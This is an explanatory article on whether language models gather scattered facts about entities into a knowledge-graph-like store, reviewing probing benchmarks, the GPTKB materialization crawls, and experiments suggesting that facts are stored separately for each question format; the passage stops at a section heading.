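# Whether Language Models Gather Scattered Facts About Entities into Something Like a Knowledge Graph

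## What it would mean for a language model to hold a knowledge graph

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A trained model can often name the author of a novel or the capital of a country without search or supplied text, so the information must come from its weights. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state from its weights alone.

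How the weights hold that knowledge is much less clear. An entity is a named thing, such as a person, city, company or book, and most of what a model can state about any one entity came from many separate documents with a few facts in each. Training may combine these facts into a single store that the model can use regardless of which document each fact came from, which is usually called consolidation. It may instead leave patchier knowledge, so that the model recalls a fact when asked one question but not another.

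### Training on separate documents

Training starts with text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes a first stage of 23.8 trillion of them. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for each token given the tokens before it, and training lowers a quantity called the loss:

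L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 2 to n.

The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on that batch. If a document contains "Vannevar Bush, born in Everett", the adjustment raises the probability of "Everett" after "Vannevar Bush, born in", so the fact gets into the weights as a by-product of better prediction.

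Models train on sequences of fixed length, which documents rarely fit. Beam's developers therefore join documents end to end with a marker between them and cut the result into sequences of about 16,000 tokens. They also restrict the model's attention, the mechanism through which a prediction draws on earlier tokens, to tokens in the same document. *Screening Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of two network designs, restricts attention in the same way. Its models learn to predict the next token in the same document, or an end marker after the last token.

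Laboratories differ in whether they mask packed documents from one another during training. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how training text marks its boundaries, reports that DeepSeek-V3's developers pack documents together without a mask, and that Llama 3's developers found masking had little effect except on very long sequences. Without a mask, a passage about Bush may follow a recipe or source code, which does not help the model learn about Bush.

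The loss for the collection is the sum of the losses for its documents. No term in that sum compares documents, and no label shows that names in different documents refer to the same person. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of its larger base model at about 47 days, so weeks can also pass between two mentions of a minor figure. The documents share only the weights, so if the model combines their facts, it must do so in the weights.

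There is some reason to expect a model to combine facts about an entity, because training rewards better prediction, and a model that has learned from earlier documents that Bush was an engineer will better predict the next document about him. But separate associations also lower the loss, such as one used for sentences that begin with Bush's name and another for sentences that end with it. If both arrangements predict equally well, the loss does not favor a single store of facts over many separate associations.

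Later stages add text of other kinds. Olmo 3's base model first trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and encyclopedias. The next 100 billion tokens include about 14 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, so the model can see the same fact both in prose and in a quiz question. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, such as example requests with good replies. Ettinger and colleagues also train a version that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. In these steps, called thinking or chain of thought, a model can write down one fact and then use it to reach another.

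### Identifiers, and their absence

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The triples form a network, with entities as nodes and relations as the links between them. The same triples are called a "knowledge base" when viewed as a database.

The best-known public example is Wikidata, which volunteers edit and which supplies some of the data in Wikipedia's information boxes. Every entity there has its own number beginning with Q, according to the University of Edinburgh's *getting started* guide. Wikidata's help page requires each item to represent one clearly identifiable concept or object. Micro-histories.ch's *Vannevar Bush* gives the American engineer's number as Q299595 and also lists the spelling "Vanevar". An editor who finds a new fact about Bush must first decide that the new source and the old ones concern the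 same man, and then attaches the fact to that number, whatever spelling the source used.

A language model's weights don't come with identifiers for entities. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) point out in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* that models train on strings of characters, with no stable identifiers for the things those strings denote. Treating a string as an entity's identity causes two kinds of mistake. The first is merging different entities that share a name, such as Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film. The surname "Bush" is a worse case, since two American presidents share it. The second is splitting one entity that has several names, such as "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region". When Hu and colleagues extract facts from a model, they assign identifiers outside the model and give each entity a label, a short description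 and a list of aliases.

They also make the stronger claim that language models "natively possess no representation of entities", which does not follow. The training text has no identifiers, but a network might still form an internal pattern that serves as one, responding similarly to "Vannevar Bush" and to "the director" in a passage about him. Whether networks do this has to be tested by experiment.

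### Vannevar Bush in three documents

Suppose a model's training text contains three documents. A local history of Everett, Massachusetts, lists Vannevar Bush among the people born there. A history of American war research names Dr. Bush as director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran nearly all US military research in the Second World War. An anthology reprints "As We May Think", a 1945 magazine essay by V. Bush about a hypothetical desk machine for storing and linking documents.

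The facts are sound. The biography in Physics History Network's *Vannevar Bush* has his birth in Everett in 1890 and his directorship from 1941, and the essay, Bush's *As We May Think* (1945), appeared under his name in the July issue of *The Atlantic*. As triples they are:

- (Vannevar Bush, birthplace, Everett)
- (Vannevar Bush, director of, Office of Scientific Research and Development)
- ("As We May Think", author, Vannevar Bush)

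Before the names are merged, the graph has six nodes in three unconnected pairs, one pair each for "Vannevar Bush", "Dr. Bush" and "V. Bush", so no path leads from the essay to Everett. Consolidation merges the three names into a single Bush node, which leaves four nodes and three links. One arrow, labeled "birthplace", runs from Bush to Everett, another, labeled "director of", runs from Bush to the wartime office, and a third, labeled "author", runs from the essay to Bush. A path now leads from the essay through Bush to Everett.

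Real documents are less tidy. *The Atlantic*'s editor introduced the essay by naming its author as director of the wartime office, so the original page contains two of the three facts. When two entities appear in the same stretch of text, which is called co-occurrence, it is hard to tell later whether a model combined separate facts or learned them together. Documents also conflict. The Physics History Network gives Bush's date of death as June 30, 1974, while other biographies give June 28. Wikidata's editors can discuss the conflict and settle it, but in training each version only raises the probability of the date it gives.

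Bush is a convenient example because Hu and colleagues began their extraction with him, a choice they call arbitrary. The resulting record, GPTKB's *Vannevar Bush*, consists of 55 statements that their software elicited from a model, including all three example facts.

### What a consolidated store should allow

If training had built something equivalent to the first drawing, a user should be able to do five things with it.

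1. Get the same answer under any phrasing. "Where was Bush born?", the unfinished sentence "Bush's birthplace was" and a multiple-choice item with four towns all call for one triple. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, make this the test of a well-designed knowledge base: every query for a fact draws on a single source of truth.

2. Start from either entity. In a graph, the link between Bush and the essay serves someone who asks for an essay by Bush and someone who asks who wrote "As We May Think". A reverse question asks for the entity that came first in the source text, given the one that came later. If a document has "Vannevar Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development", then "Who directed that office?" is a reverse question. In the extracted knowledge base, GPTKB's *Everett, Massachusetts, United States* lists Bush under "birthplaceOf",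 and Bush's record lists Everett under "placeOfBirth". A graph needs to store that link only once. Here the software asked the model about the man and about the town separately, so the agreement was not automatic.

3. Join two facts. "In what town was the author of 'As We May Think' born?" is a two-hop question, one whose answer needs two facts that share an entity. Bush is the bridge entity, which the question never names. A model that uses thinking can write his name first and so turn the problem into two easy questions. Without thinking, it has to get from the essay to the town in a single pass through the network.

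4. Infer what no document contains. None of the three documents mentions Bush's language, and few biographers would bother to. His birthplace, his government post and his American magazine essay together make it all but certain that he spoke English. A store with those facts in one place has what it needs for the inference, while three unconnected scraps support it less well.

5. List the entity's properties consistently. Two requests for everything about Bush should produce the same facts, and these should match the answers to single questions. Nothing that belongs to someone else should creep in. Bush's record in GPTKB fails on that last point: among the links pointing back to him is one from *The Fountains of Paradise*, a novel whose main character is a fictional engineer called Vannevar Morgan.

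In a graph database, looking up a triple, reading a link backwards, following two links in a row and printing a list are all operations on the same data, and only inference needs extra rules. A neural network doesn't guarantee that these abilities come together, so a model may have some without others. It might list many accurate facts about Bush and still fail to name him when someone describes his office. It might also answer correctly that Bush wrote the essay and that he came from Everett, but get the two-hop question wrong.

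Correct answers also need careful interpretation. A model that stores nothing about Everett could still guess that Bush came from Massachusetts, because he spent much of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Errors are no easier to interpret. LLMpedia is an encyclopedia whose articles language models write from their weights alone. GPT-5-mini's article on Vannevar Bush gets his date of birth right to the day but gives the wrong birthplace, Searsport, Maine. DeepSeek V3.2's article correctly gives Everett, Massachusetts. The GPT-5-mini article alone doesn't show whether the model never stored the correct town or stored it and would produce it for a differently worded request.

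### Three views

Some researchers hold that a model's weights contain a knowledge base that one can write out. This idea goes back to 2019, when researchers first probed models as knowledge bases. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a companion to Hu and colleagues' work, describes the aim as turning "latent parametric knowledge into a structured, queryable, and inspectable resource". *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which packages the method as a tool, treats the output as a lower bound on what the model holds.

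Elhelo and colleagues argue that a model stores a fact separately for each way of asking, so an open question and a multiple-choice item about the capital of France draw on different weights. On their account, what a model knows depends on how someone asks, so the comparison with a knowledge base fails.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) argues that the leading models have stored most facts and that the problem is recall, meaning the ability to produce a stored fact when asked. The paper counts a fact as encoded, or present in the weights, if the model can supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the source.

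The last two positions are hard to tell apart just by asking the model questions. If a model gets a fact right in an open question but wrong in multiple choice, it may have stored the fact only for open questions, or it may have a single stored copy that it sometimes fails to recall.

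## The view that a model's weights hold a knowledge base that can be written out

Researchers who hold this view think that training has already collected the facts and that the remaining problem is extracting them. They prompt a model to output facts in a format that a database can store, then save the answers in bulk, a process they call materialization. The work started in 2019 with about 51,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences and had reached graphs of 100 million triples by 2025.

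### From blanks to the first crawl

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). By their definition, a model knows the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it correctly fills the blank in the cloze sentence "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one template per relation, inserted the subject, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank, without any fine-tuning. A model's score is the share of facts for which it ranks the right word first.

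The best of their six models was BERT-large, which has 340 million weights and learned by filling in blanked-out words rather than predicting the next word. They compared it with software that extracts triples from sentences and, for the quiz-like questions, with DrQA, which searches a store of documents for answers.

| Source of facts | Facts | BERT-large | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (birthplaces, birth dates, places of death) | 5,527 | 10.5% | 7.6% |
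| T-REx (41 Wikidata relations) | 34,039 | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| ConceptNet (common sense, such as "Birds have feathers") | 11,458 | 19.2% | none |
| SQuAD (questions rewritten as blanks) | 305 | 17.4% | 37.5% |

The T-REx row is the best evidence for the view. BERT-large, using only its weights, nearly equaled extraction software that received the sentences stating the facts and generous help in matching names to entities. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", the model reached 74.5%. But always guessing a relation's most common answer would score 22.0% on T-REx, only about ten points below BERT-large's overall score. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences. Accuracy also rose with how often the object appeared in the training text, but not with how often the subject did, which is a little hard to square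 with the idea that facts are filed under the subject's name.

They described their scores as a lower bound, since another template might have drawn out a fact that theirs missed. Later work in this line relies on the same argument.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used ordinary questions instead of blanks. They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model on question-and-answer pairs without providing the documents that contain the answers, a setup they call closed-book question answering. On the trivia collection TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million weights to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. Extra training on Wikipedia sentences with the names and dates blanked out raised accuracy to 60.5%. On WebQuestions, which draws its questions from web searches, their best model scored 42.8%, just ahead of the best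 system that could search documents.

Even these scores may be too low. When the team read 150 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, 57 turned out to be reworded correct answers, correct answers missing from the key, or replies to questions that nobody could answer without more context. One question asked where the US launches space shuttles. The model named a launch pad at Kennedy Space Center, but the key listed only "florida". Larger models could state more facts, but how they arranged those facts was unclear. Roberts and colleagues wrote that their model "distributes knowledge in its parameters in an inexplicable way".

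Both experiments checked the model against a list of facts. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, began with only the name of an entity. Their procedure, LMCRAWL, prompts GPT-3 for the relations that apply to an entity such as Alan Turing, then for the objects of each relation. For an optional second hop, it repeats the process on the entities it has found. It tries several wordings of each relation and keeps an object only if at least two wordings produce it. The examples in the prompt include questions that GPT-3 had earlier got wrong, paired with the answer "Don't know", so that the model learns to decline.

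With these precautions, 83.3% of the facts LMCRAWL extracted across 100 test entities were true, compared with 54.6% for a plain version without them. For 20 very famous entities, LMCRAWL reached 91.5%. The graphs were small, averaging 13 facts after one hop and about 70 after two in the validation runs. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two hops because of cost, and because a mistake at one node spreads to everything the crawl finds from there.

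### Availability bias

The main argument for crawling is that a fixed test covers only what its designers thought to ask about. Advocates of materialization call this availability bias, after Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 work on how people judge frequency by what comes easily to mind. A model's weights could hold many facts about hobbies or periods of art that a benchmark built from Wikidata would never test. A high score doesn't imply broad knowledge either, because the questions may happen to cover the subjects on which the model does well.

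Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* that their crawl produced triples for which Wikidata has no property, including 342,000 on historical significance, 84,000 on art style and 24,000 on hobbies. In the newest crawl, 36.8% of sampled entities had no Wikidata entry, and human checkers could confirm about nine in ten of those on the web.

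The argument is sound as a criticism of benchmarks, but crawling reduces the experimenter's influence without removing it. The experimenter still writes the prompt, decides that facts should be triples and limits the search to named entities, which leaves out knowledge such as how to bake bread. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) build a benchmark from open requests, such as "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King", covering 10,000 entities. They draw the entities from Wikipedia titles and require each to have at least ten statements on Wikidata, so their choice of topics brings back some of the bias. They also find that making models follow a standard vocabulary changes how many facts the models produce.

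### The GPTKB procedure

GPTKB, built by Simon Razniewski's group in Dresden, is the largest attempt to write out a model's knowledge as a knowledge base. The crawl for the first build worked as follows.

1. The software sends GPT-4o-mini the name "Vannevar Bush" and asks for all the facts it knows as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
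2. Bush's record in this build has 41 triples. The software asks the same model which of the objects are named entities. MIT, his affiliation, and Everett, his birthplace, qualify; a date or a descriptive phrase doesn't. Without a good filter, early attempts wandered off into translations and word meanings.
3. MIT and Everett join a queue, and each gets the request that Bush got. The crawl is breadth-first, which means that it handles every entity one step from Bush before any entity two steps away. It reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.
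4. It stopped after ten layers. By then the software had asked about 5.8 million names, and GPT-4o-mini had returned facts for 2.9 million.

The raw output was messy, with 788,000 relation names, among them "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA". To merge them, the software sorts the names by frequency and compares each with all the more frequent ones. The comparison uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. A name joins its closest match if their similarity exceeds a threshold:

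threshold(r) = 1.4 × log f(r) / log f_max, kept between 0.75 and 0.95,

where f(r) is the number of times the relation occurs and f_max is the count for the most frequent one. With f_max at about three million, a relation used fewer than roughly 3,000 times merges at a similarity of 0.75, while one used more than about 25,000 times needs 0.95. Rare names therefore disappear more readily. This left 567,000 relations. The same method cut the classes, such as "film" or "company", from 103,000 to 4,715.

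According to Hu and colleagues, the choice of seed hardly matters because general knowledge is so densely linked that any well-connected starting point leads to the same large region. The prompt matters more. They added suggested numbers of triples to it because without them the model returned similar amounts for famous and obscure entities. In the finished graph, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, both numbers suggested in the prompt, and most other entities have close to one of those numbers. The length of a record is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has stored on that entity.

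The group repeated the crawl with newer models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 and the same basic method. For version 2.0, GPT-5.1 supplied the facts and the cheaper GPT-5-mini processed the entities.

| Build | Model | Entities | Triples | Running time | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | 27 hours | $3,500 |
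| v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

Low cost is a large part of the appeal. The first build cost about $0.0001 per correct triple, compared with published estimates of $2 to $6 for knowledge bases that people write by hand. But the group estimated that a full crawl of GPT-4o, a larger model, would have cost about $825,000.

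None of these totals measures all the knowledge a model holds. The first two crawls stopped at a fixed depth, and in version 2.0 the software queried GPT-5.1 on only about a million of the 1.6 million entities, so the rest appear only as objects in other entities' triples. The drop from 6.1 million entities to 1.6 million doesn't mean GPT-5.1 holds less knowledge than GPT-4.1.

### Telling namesakes apart

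The early builds identified entities by their names. Hu and colleagues count 365 Eurozone members in those builds and 30 in version 2.0, while the actual number is 21. The new method uses identifiers and descriptions to resolve identities during the crawl, because a mistaken identity would otherwise affect every later request.

Suppose GPT-5.1, asked about the French actor Mathieu Amalric, returns the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). The software looks up the five existing entities with the most similar names and shows them to GPT-5-mini with their descriptions and the new triple. GPT-5-mini can pick one of them, reject them all or abstain. Here the only existing entity called Munich is a city, which can't be an actor's notable work, so GPT-5-mini rejects the match. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the 2005 film.

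A further check compares this description with those of other entities that have exactly the same name. This check is for names such as "Faculty of Law", which 309 separate entities share, too many to fit in a list of five candidates. If nothing matches, the film gets its own identifier. When the film reaches the front of the queue, the request to GPT-5.1 includes the description, so the model lists facts about the film and not the city.

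The same steps also merge different names for one entity. Given the triple (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple), GPT-5-mini matched "The Big Apple" to the existing entry for New York City, and the software added the nickname to that entry's aliases. The United States ended up with 128 names. *GPTKB 2.0* describes a web interface where users can open a matching decision and see the candidates and the prompt behind it.

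If the software processed "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, it would create two entries for the city, because neither name would be recorded yet for the other to match. It therefore groups similar names and processes only the earliest in each group until a name has come up more than 50 times.

Hu and colleagues checked 400 cases by hand, 100 of each of four kinds. The software was right in 98 of the 100 cases where it merged mentions with the same name, and in 91 of the 100 where it merged mentions with different names. All 100 pairs of namesakes that it had kept apart were different entities. For 95 of 100 entities, the checkers found no leftover duplicate among the closest names. One mistake combined two Italian noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart.

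### GPTKB Studio and epistemic twins

Until late 2026 this method had produced a handful of large graphs, each from a single run. *GPTKB Studio*, released in November 2026, lets anyone run a crawl from a web browser. The user chooses the model, topic, seed and language, and can cap the time, the cost or the number of entities. A crawl on San Francisco might go from the Golden Gate Bridge to Alcatraz to Al Capone. Restricting the topic also means a crawl can finish. One on Germany, started from Berlin, ran out of new entities after 6.3 days, with 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples.

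Its merges were less reliable than those in the big build. In tests with smaller open models, 78% of merges into an existing entity were correct, but the sample was only 61 decisions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 66% to 89%. A typical error merged "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", into the Babylonian god Shamash. A cautious setting, which offers a match only if the names are similar enough, raised accuracy from 73% to 87%. It also left more duplicates, and a graph of ancient Babylon grew from 662 entities to 1,104.

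The group's larger ambition, set out in the position paper *Epistemic Twins* (2026), is to build "large-scale symbolic approximations of LLMs in human-readable formats". The paper presents these twins as a third way to study models, alongside benchmarks and mechanistic interpretability, which traces outputs back to particular weights. It argues that both of those require researchers to know in advance what to look for. According to *GPTKB Studio*, twins should eventually accompany models as a standard audit document, just as developers now publish model cards, which are short reports describing a model and its tests. A twin need not consist of triples, since a similar recursive crawl produced the articles in *LLMPEDIA* (2026).

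An auditor with such a graph could run a database query instead of thousands of prompts. One query on version 2.0 finds 70,000 male and 34,000 female entries. In the first build, 549 triples give the year 2023 and 75 give 2024. This drop fits the 2023 end date of GPT-4o-mini's training data and suggests that the crawl reflects what the model learned. The graph's use in audits is limited, though, because triples in version 2.0 lack sources and vary in accuracy, and a new model needs a new crawl.

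### Does a readable graph show a graph inside?

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that the weights contain anything like a graph. The answers are triples because the prompt specifies that format, and software outside the model assigns identifiers, merges names and creates the links. A model with only a loose collection of associations about Bush could still write 41 statements about him on request, and the pipeline would attach them to one node.

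Advocates mostly reply that they never claimed otherwise. Cohen and colleagues adopt what they call a dispositional view of belief, in which a model believes whatever it states and knows whatever it states that is true. In the paper on the first GPTKB build, "belief base" is as acceptable a name as "knowledge base". The paper claims that its output meets only a minimal definition of knowledge, one of those that Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt from philosophy to language models in *Defining Knowledge*, because the graph contains false and inconsistent statements. Hu and colleagues call version 2.0 a "materialized approximation" of the model's beliefs.

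A stronger defense of this view is that a company has a database if queries return the right records, regardless of how the data is laid out on disk. By that standard, a neural network could hold a knowledge base however its weights are arranged. The standard is fair, but the crawl applies only a small part of it. The software prompts the model for an entity's properties in one format, always starting from the subject. It doesn't compare the answers with those to differently worded questions, and it never requires the model to combine two facts without writing down the first. When the crawl does return both directions of a link, as with spouses, they often don't match.

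The crawl did sometimes query one entity under several names by accident. The first build has separate records for "Elbe", "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and two other versions of the name. Their contents overlap heavily, so the names clearly lead to much of the same information. But three records give the river's length as 1,094 km and two give 1,091 km. A database with one entry for the Elbe would return one figure. The difference could come from a single store read with some noise, or from five sets of associations learned from similar texts.

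The lower-bound argument accounts for facts that the model has and the prompt misses, but not for triples that the model makes up on the spot, some of which will be true by luck or good guessing. GPT-4o-mini produced a series of fictional characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72" by changing the number, which looks more like continuing a pattern than recalling stored facts. The group's estimate that GPT-4o-mini has at most 79 weights for each stored triple counts all 101 million triples, true or not, and relies on an unofficial guess at the model's size.

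So the reply works for auditing, which is concerned with what a model will state. It leaves open whether the model combined the facts in training or the pipeline combined them afterwards. Not all of the first crawl's four authors have kept to the view. Two of them, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson, also co-wrote the 2026 paper arguing that models store facts separately for each way of asking.

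## The view that facts are stored separately for each way of asking

Elhelo and colleagues argue that language models lack the single source of truth expected of a knowledge base, which they call task-invariance. Their experiments date from 2026, but researchers noticed within months of the first LAMA results that a model's answers depended on the prompt.

### Early trouble with prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, reran the T-REx part of LAMA with prompts that they mined from Wikipedia or made by paraphrasing. BERT ranked Intel first when given "DirectX is developed by", but correctly ranked Microsoft first when the prompt asked who "released the DirectX". Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about athletes' positions raised accuracy by 23.2 points. Over all 41 relations, the accuracy of the smaller BERT-base rose from 31.1%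 with the original prompts to 39.6% with a weighted mix of prompts, and to 52.6% if a fact counted as known whenever any one prompt produced it. Like Petroni and colleagues, they read the original scores as a lower bound on what the model knows.

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued that BERT was often guessing a typical answer from the wording of the prompt rather than recalling a fact about the subject. They built a second test with the same relations but with the correct answers spread evenly, so that no city was a safe guess for a birthplace. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%, but the distribution of its answers barely changed. Its five most frequent answers per relation still covered 52% of cases, while the five most common correct answers covered under 8%. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving only "[blank] was born in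 [blank]". For more than half the relations, the predictions still correlated above 0.6 with those the model made when the name was included.

Some of the improved prompts also look odd. For the relation "work location", "x was born in y" scored 40% and "x used to work in y" scored 11%. The first prompt presumably scores higher because it suggests cities that are common in the answer key. This weakens the lower-bound argument, because a correct answer that only one prompt in dozens produces may be a lucky guess.

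*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested how often models give the same answer when a fact is phrased differently. The test used 328 fill-in-the-blank phrasings for 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", and the models could choose only among plausible answers. BERT-large gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of phrasings. It got 48.1% of facts right with the standard phrasing, but only 29.5% right with every phrasing. For Adriaan Pauw's birthplace, it filled the blank with Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the phrasing. The network's internal activity at the blank grouped mostly by sentence pattern rather than by subject.

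Newer models still have this problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, lowered accuracy by 12% to 13% in models with one to eight billion weights. It also reports that frontier models were sensitive to phrasing.

Researchers disagree about how much consistency to demand. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, argue that expecting a model always to be consistent is too rigid, because a model that has learned little about a subject spreads its probability over many answers. They would prefer a model to be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. Among the 26 models they tested, larger ones were more consistent even when wrong, so consistent answers don't prove that a model has the facts right.

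None of this work located the facts. A model with one record per fact could still misread an awkward phrasing.

### Six formats and a prediction about training

Elhelo and colleagues varied what the model has to do with a fact, as well as how the question is worded. They used five relations: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, the countries where landmarks are located, the cities where companies are headquartered, and the instruments that musicians play. They took 46 facts from each relation, 230 in total, and wrote ten wordings for each combination of relation and format.

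| Format | Example | Facts that arrived on time (7B model) |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 31.9% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?" with two options | 41.9% |
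| Verification | "The capital city of France is Paris." True or false? | 65.3% |

The last column comes from an experiment on training. If all six formats read one store, a fact that the model can produce in one format should be available in every other format that the model has learned to handle. Write E(f, t) for the first saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, at which it reliably gives fact f in format t. Write E(t) for the first checkpoint at which it handles format t at all, meaning that it reliably gives at least a quarter of the facts. The prediction is:

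E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, any other format), E(t) )

"Reliably" means the probability of the answer's first token, averaged over the ten wordings and adjusted for guessing, is above 0.6. Suppose the model first answers the open question about France reliably at training step 90,000. It begins to be able to answer multiple-choice questions at about step 99,000, so it should be picking Paris from a list by then. If it starts to do so only at step 300,000, the prediction is wrong.

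Elhelo and colleagues tested this on two versions of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, because its developers publish the intermediate checkpoints. They used 105 checkpoints of the smaller model, from early training to the finished assistant. They had 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format after dropping those that couldn't test the prediction, such as a fact paired with the format in which it first appeared. The prediction failed for 47.9% of these pairs, and for 50.3% of 1,074 pairs in the larger model. If the model had meanwhile lost the fact in the other formats, they excluded the pair when the prediction failed but kept it when the prediction held, which favors the single-store view.

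Those failure rates are high, but some of the failures probably have causes other than separate storage. Picking Paris from a list with Hanoi and Sofia takes less knowledge than producing it, as Elhelo and colleagues accept, so a model could pass one test and fail the other on a half-learned fact that it stores only once. Consistent with this, when verification is excluded as a target, facts the model had acquired in a format with supplied answers carried over only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it had first produced itself. The completion format adds another difficulty, because "The capital city of France is" can properly continue with "a" or "located", and a model that divides its probability among these may miss the 0.6 threshold even if it knows the capital. The failure rates also depend on the threshold. At 0.8, the larger model's rate drops to 33.5%, on about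 two-thirds as many pairs, while the smaller model's stays at 49.2%.

A statistical test on the 7B model uses the same answers differently. It splits the log-probability of the correct answer into parts:

log p = average + fact + format + (fact × format) + wording

The argument is that if a model kept its facts in a single store, some facts would be better known and some formats harder, but no fact would be unusually hard in one particular format, so the fact × format term should be zero. The term was nonzero at every checkpoint, and its share of the variance grew from 4% early in training to 23% in the finished model. The fact alone explained 35% of the variance and the wording 39%, so rewording a question within a format mattered more than the pairing of fact and format.

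The tiny p-values make this test look more decisive than it is. Probabilities can't go above 1, so a famous capital might score near the top in every format while an obscure one scores lower only in the hard formats. That would produce an interaction even if every format drew on the same store of facts.

### Switching off parts of the network

Elhelo and colleagues sought more direct evidence by looking for parts of the network needed to recall a fact in one format but not in others. They used OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights and Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion. They dropped the completion format, which doesn't suit chat models, and added two-hop questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis.

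Their tool is a mask, a list of on-off switches for the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its neurons, which process it at each token. The model's weights stay fixed while a training procedure adjusts the switches to minimize

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + 10 × L(sparsity).

For France's capital as an open question, the terms work as follows.

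- Necessity: switching off the selected parts should push the probability of "Paris" down to chance.
- Sufficiency: the software replaces "France" in the question with a meaningless string such as "xx", then copies in the selected parts' activity from a run with the original question. The model should answer "Paris" again.
- Specificity: neither operation should change the answers about other countries in the same format, or about France's capital in other formats.
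- Sparsity: the mask should select as few parts as possible.

Elhelo and colleagues made one mask per format for each fact, without reusing parts from earlier masks. They then tested the masks on wordings not used in the search.

In the case presented as representative, which tested official languages in the 7B OLMo 2, switching off a mask cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Copying the activity back recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by scrambling the question. The pattern held in the 27-billion-weight Gemma, where switching off a mask cut accuracy by 10% to 93% on its own fact and format and by at most 2% elsewhere.

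Even without the ban on sharing, two masks for the same fact were mostly separate, with about 5% of their combined neurons in common. That is still roughly twelve times the overlap of random selections from the same layers, so the formats do seem to share something.

The amount of sharing varies by format. Elhelo and colleagues scored each mask for entanglement, where 0 means that removal eliminates the target and affects nothing else. Verification averaged 0.25 and negative multiple choice 0.24, compared with 0.15 for ordinary multiple choice, 0.12 for open questions and 0.09 for two-hop questions. One likely reason for the higher scores is that judging a supplied answer uses machinery that the model also uses for other judgments. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that claim checking uses such machinery, but far more in Gemma-3-12B than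 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the amount of sharing may also depend on the model. Formats in which the model produces the answer can overlap too. In the largest Gemma, activity from the fill-in-the-blank masks recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.

The masks also partly explain why thinking helps models state facts. On landmarks in the 9-billion-weight Gemma, removing a format's own mask cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it could think first. Removing the most damaging mask from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with thinking. Elhelo and colleagues infer that thinking draws on the parameters of several formats. This is plausible, because a model reasoning about a multiple-choice question often writes the fact out as an ordinary sentence. But a damaged model also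 has more chances to make errors in a longer text.

### Separate stores or separate routes?

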